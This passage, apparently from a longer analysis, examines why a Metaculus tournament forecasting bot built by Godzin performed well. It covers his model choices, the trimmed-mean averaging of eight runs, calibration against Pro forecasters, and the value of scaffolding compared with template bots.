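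A site-wide rate also suits grouped questions poorly. If exactly one of ten candidates will win, 10% of those questions resolve Yes, whatever happens on the rest of the site. A rate for the specific kind of event should be more useful, and Schoenegger asked for one in his prompt. Survey evidence on whether calculating base rates helps is mixed. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that 40% of the top 15 prize winners in fall 2025 calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half of winners. In its spring 2026 survey, the correlation between doing so and a bot's score was only 0.02.

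Using one prompt for two companies' models may also have made the bot's forecasts worse. In *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (christian and Wilson, 2025), a program searched for better prompts, which improved GPT-4.1-nano significantly, GPT-4.1 moderately and DeepSeek-R1 not at all. Prompts tuned for one model seemed to work well on others from the same company and less well on other companies' models. But when Metaculus later ran the tuned GPT-4.1 prompt in the fall 2025 tournament, it averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the ordinary prompt.

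### Three runs of GPT-4o and five of Claude

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Godzin used the October 2024 version. The four template bots give some idea of how good his choice of models was. Their average peer scores over all the questions in the tournament were:

| Model in the template bot | Average peer score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 6.6 | 1.0 to 12.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 3.6 | -1.9 to 9.0 |
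| GPT-4o | 1.3 | -3.6 to 6.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | -9.9 | -17.6 to -2.2 |

Godzin gave more runs to the better of his two models, although the gap between them could easily be due to chance. Using the October version of Claude instead of the June one probably mattered more. That comparison is also weak evidence, since the bot with the June version had come 13th of 55 one quarter earlier.

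He did not use o1-preview, the best of the four, and has not publicly explained why. One possible reason is cost. According to Metaculus, most participants avoided o1-preview's successor, o1, in early 2025 because it was expensive.

Combining two weaker models can make up for the lack of a stronger one, but it usually doesn't. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups and tested 1,121 pairs in which both models were less accurate than the best in their group. Only 6% of these pairs matched or beat the top model with a simple average, and 28% did with weights learned from other questions. The best pair in each group, chosen in hindsight, matched or beat the top model in 8 of the 16 groups with a simple average and in 11 with learned weights.

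Godzin's task was easier than this test suggests, because o1-preview was only three points ahead of Claude, while Peng and colleagues compared each pair with the best of 7 to 18 models. Even so, the study gives little reason to assume that mixing GPT-4o with Claude was as good as using o1-preview.

### The trimmed mean

The bot drops the two most extreme of the eight probabilities and averages the other six, producing a trimmed mean. Metaculus noted that Godzin did not use the median.

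The description doesn't define "most extreme". The program might drop the highest and lowest values, which is the usual form of trimming, or the two values farthest from the rest, even if both are on the same side. The table uses an example in which the eight runs return 10%, 12%, 15%, 15%, 18%, 20%, 45% and 60%. It shows the forecast each method would submit and how that forecast's log score, times 100, would compare with the average score of the eight separate runs.

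| Method | Forecast | Gain if Yes | Gain if No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 24.4% | 19.5 | 3.2 |
| Drop the highest and lowest | 20.8% | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| Median | 16.5% | -19.5 | 13.1 |
| Drop the two farthest from the median | 15.0% | -29.1 | 14.9 |

Only the plain mean is guaranteed to do at least as well as the average run, because the log of an average is never lower than the average of the logs. Trimming gives up that guarantee to protect against a stray run. In this example, dropping both high values helps if they came from a misreading, but makes the forecast much worse if those two runs had noticed something the others missed.

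Trimming also prevents a single outlier from undoing the effect of the scoring advice. If seven runs give 1% and one gives 30%, the plain mean is 4.6%, well above the seven confident forecasts. Either version of Godzin's rule removes the 30% and returns 1%.

The rule can also change the balance between the models. Claude supplies five of the eight forecasts, or 62.5%. Its share rises to 83% if the program drops two GPT-4o forecasts and falls to 50% if it drops two of Claude's. Dropping the two most distant values would tend to reduce GPT-4o's share whenever its three runs disagree with Claude's five.

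Godzin's reason for preferring an average to the median is not public. An average may give finer gradations. Another bot builder complained to Metaculus that models tend to forecast in steps of 5 or 10 points and that taking the median reduces precision. The average of the six forecasts left after trimming can take many more values than the median of all eight, which is always one of the forecasts or halfway between two of them.

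### How much averaging helps

The exact method seems to matter much less than averaging at all. Alur and colleagues ran their system ten times per question and compared several ways of combining the results:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run, chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Plain mean | 0.1140 |
| Trimmed mean (highest and lowest dropped) | 0.1142 |
| Median | 0.1138 |

All three averages beat a single run by about ten times the difference between them. On a separate set of 1,610 market questions, most of the improvement came from the first five runs, so Godzin's eight were probably enough. Averaging also looks like a better choice than asking another model to merge the forecasts. The merging model that Alur and colleagues tried scored 0.1168 because it gave too much weight to outliers. A merging model did better than the plain mean, at 0.1125, only when it could run new searches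 to settle disagreements.

Each of those ten runs did its own research, but Godzin's eight seem to have shared theirs, which limits how much averaging can reduce the error. If every run's error has the same variance and any two errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging eight runs reduces the variance by 17.5%, and averaging more runs can't reduce it by more than 20%.

This is the case for mixing models, whose errors should be less alike than those of one model run repeatedly. Godzin planned to add Gemini and DeepSeek in early 2025, and Metaculus now recommends combining three to seven runs from different model families. But adding models doesn't always help. When Peng and colleagues increased the number of weaker models from two to three, four and five, the best combination with learned weights matched or beat the top model in 11 groups, then 12, then 11 again.

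The tournament evidence for averaging was strong in the second quarter of 2025 but had disappeared by spring 2026. Metaculus surveyed 19 prize winners after the 2025 quarter and found that those who combined several forecasts scored 1,799 more points in total (95% interval 1,017 to 2,582), or about 5 per question, after adjustment for the share of questions they answered. In spring 2026, it found slightly negative correlations with score for both averaging (-0.19, p = 0.24) and using more than one model (-0.10). Neither is distinguishable from zero, and both surveys consist largely or entirely of prize winners.

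Averaging probably helped Godzin's bot, but it can't explain much of the bot's lead over the other good bots of late 2024, because about 75% of the winners in Metaculus's survey that quarter also made repeated model calls and took the mean or median.

### Calibration and the largest disagreements

The bot's final forecasts appeared well calibrated but were more cautious than the Pros' forecasts, which is appropriate for a forecaster who knows less. If the bot's probabilities were right on average, pushing them towards 0% or 100% would have lowered its expected score, even though Alur and colleagues improved their own system this way.

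In the third quarter of 2024, by contrast, the Metaculus bot team's median forecast had looked underconfident. Godzin's prompt and trimming may have balanced caution and confidence better, or a single bot may be less cautious than the median of nine bots.

The bot's five worst results against the Pros all came on questions that resolved Yes, and its five best on questions that resolved No. On all ten, the bot gave probabilities between 3% and 37% while the Pros gave between 60% and 91%, so it scored worse than they did when the answer was Yes and better when it was No. The even split between Yes and No doesn't show who was right more often, because Metaculus picked five questions from each end of the list.

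Metaculus calculated that if the bot's probabilities on its five worst questions had been right, all five events would have happened less than once in a thousand tries. Multiplying the forecasts gives about one in 4,300. The calculation makes the bot look worse than it was, because Metaculus picked these questions for having gone badly. Any forecaster's five worst results will look very unlikely by their own probabilities.

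The bot's forecasts on these questions could have been too low because of the 35% base rate, a principle favouring the status quo, or missing information. A strong general bias towards No should have made the bot poorly calibrated, with events happening more often than it predicted. Metaculus saw no sign of that, so missing information on particular questions is the more likely cause.

### Models and scaffolding

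Comparing pgodzinai with the template bot that used the same version of Claude comes closest to testing everything Godzin built. On the 280 bot-only questions, pgodzinai averaged 13.2 points and the template bot 6.2. If the errors in the two averages were independent, the lead of 7.0 points would be about 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The lead probably overstates Godzin's advantage, because he attracted attention by winning, and winners tend to have been lucky. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of his scaffolding, because three of his eight runs used GPT-4o.

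Changing the model could make a bigger difference than that. Template bots with the same prompt and news source had scores that ranged over 16.5 points, from the June version of Claude to o1-preview. In the first quarter of 2025, a template bot with o1 beat every other entrant. Metaculus concluded that models matter more than prompts, and repeated this conclusion after the second quarter.

Most prize winners that could be compared with a template bot on the same model scored only slightly higher than it. The clear exception was twsummerbot, a hobbyist's prize-winning bot that used GPT-4o for its forecasts, made 50 to 100 model calls per question and could use tools as it worked. According to Metaculus, it averaged 5.51 points in early 2025, while the template bot on GPT-4o averaged -5.53, and the intervals around the two averages did not overlap. Good scaffolding could therefore add about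 11 points, even on an ageing model.

Scaffolding mattered more once nearly everyone had a strong model. Of the 39 builders who answered Metaculus's fall 2025 survey, 34 used a frontier model. The top five bots with scaffolding beat their template counterparts by 5 to 11 points per question, which Metaculus equates with about nine months of model progress. The best standard template bot placed second in mid-2025, 14th in the fall and, by Metaculus's count, 18th in spring 2026.

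Godzin's win fits this later pattern better than the early 2025 slogan suggests. The top five bots of late 2024 relied mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as his did. His choice of models can explain why he beat bots that used weaker ones, but his lead over his closest rivals must have come mostly from what he built around the models, or from luck.
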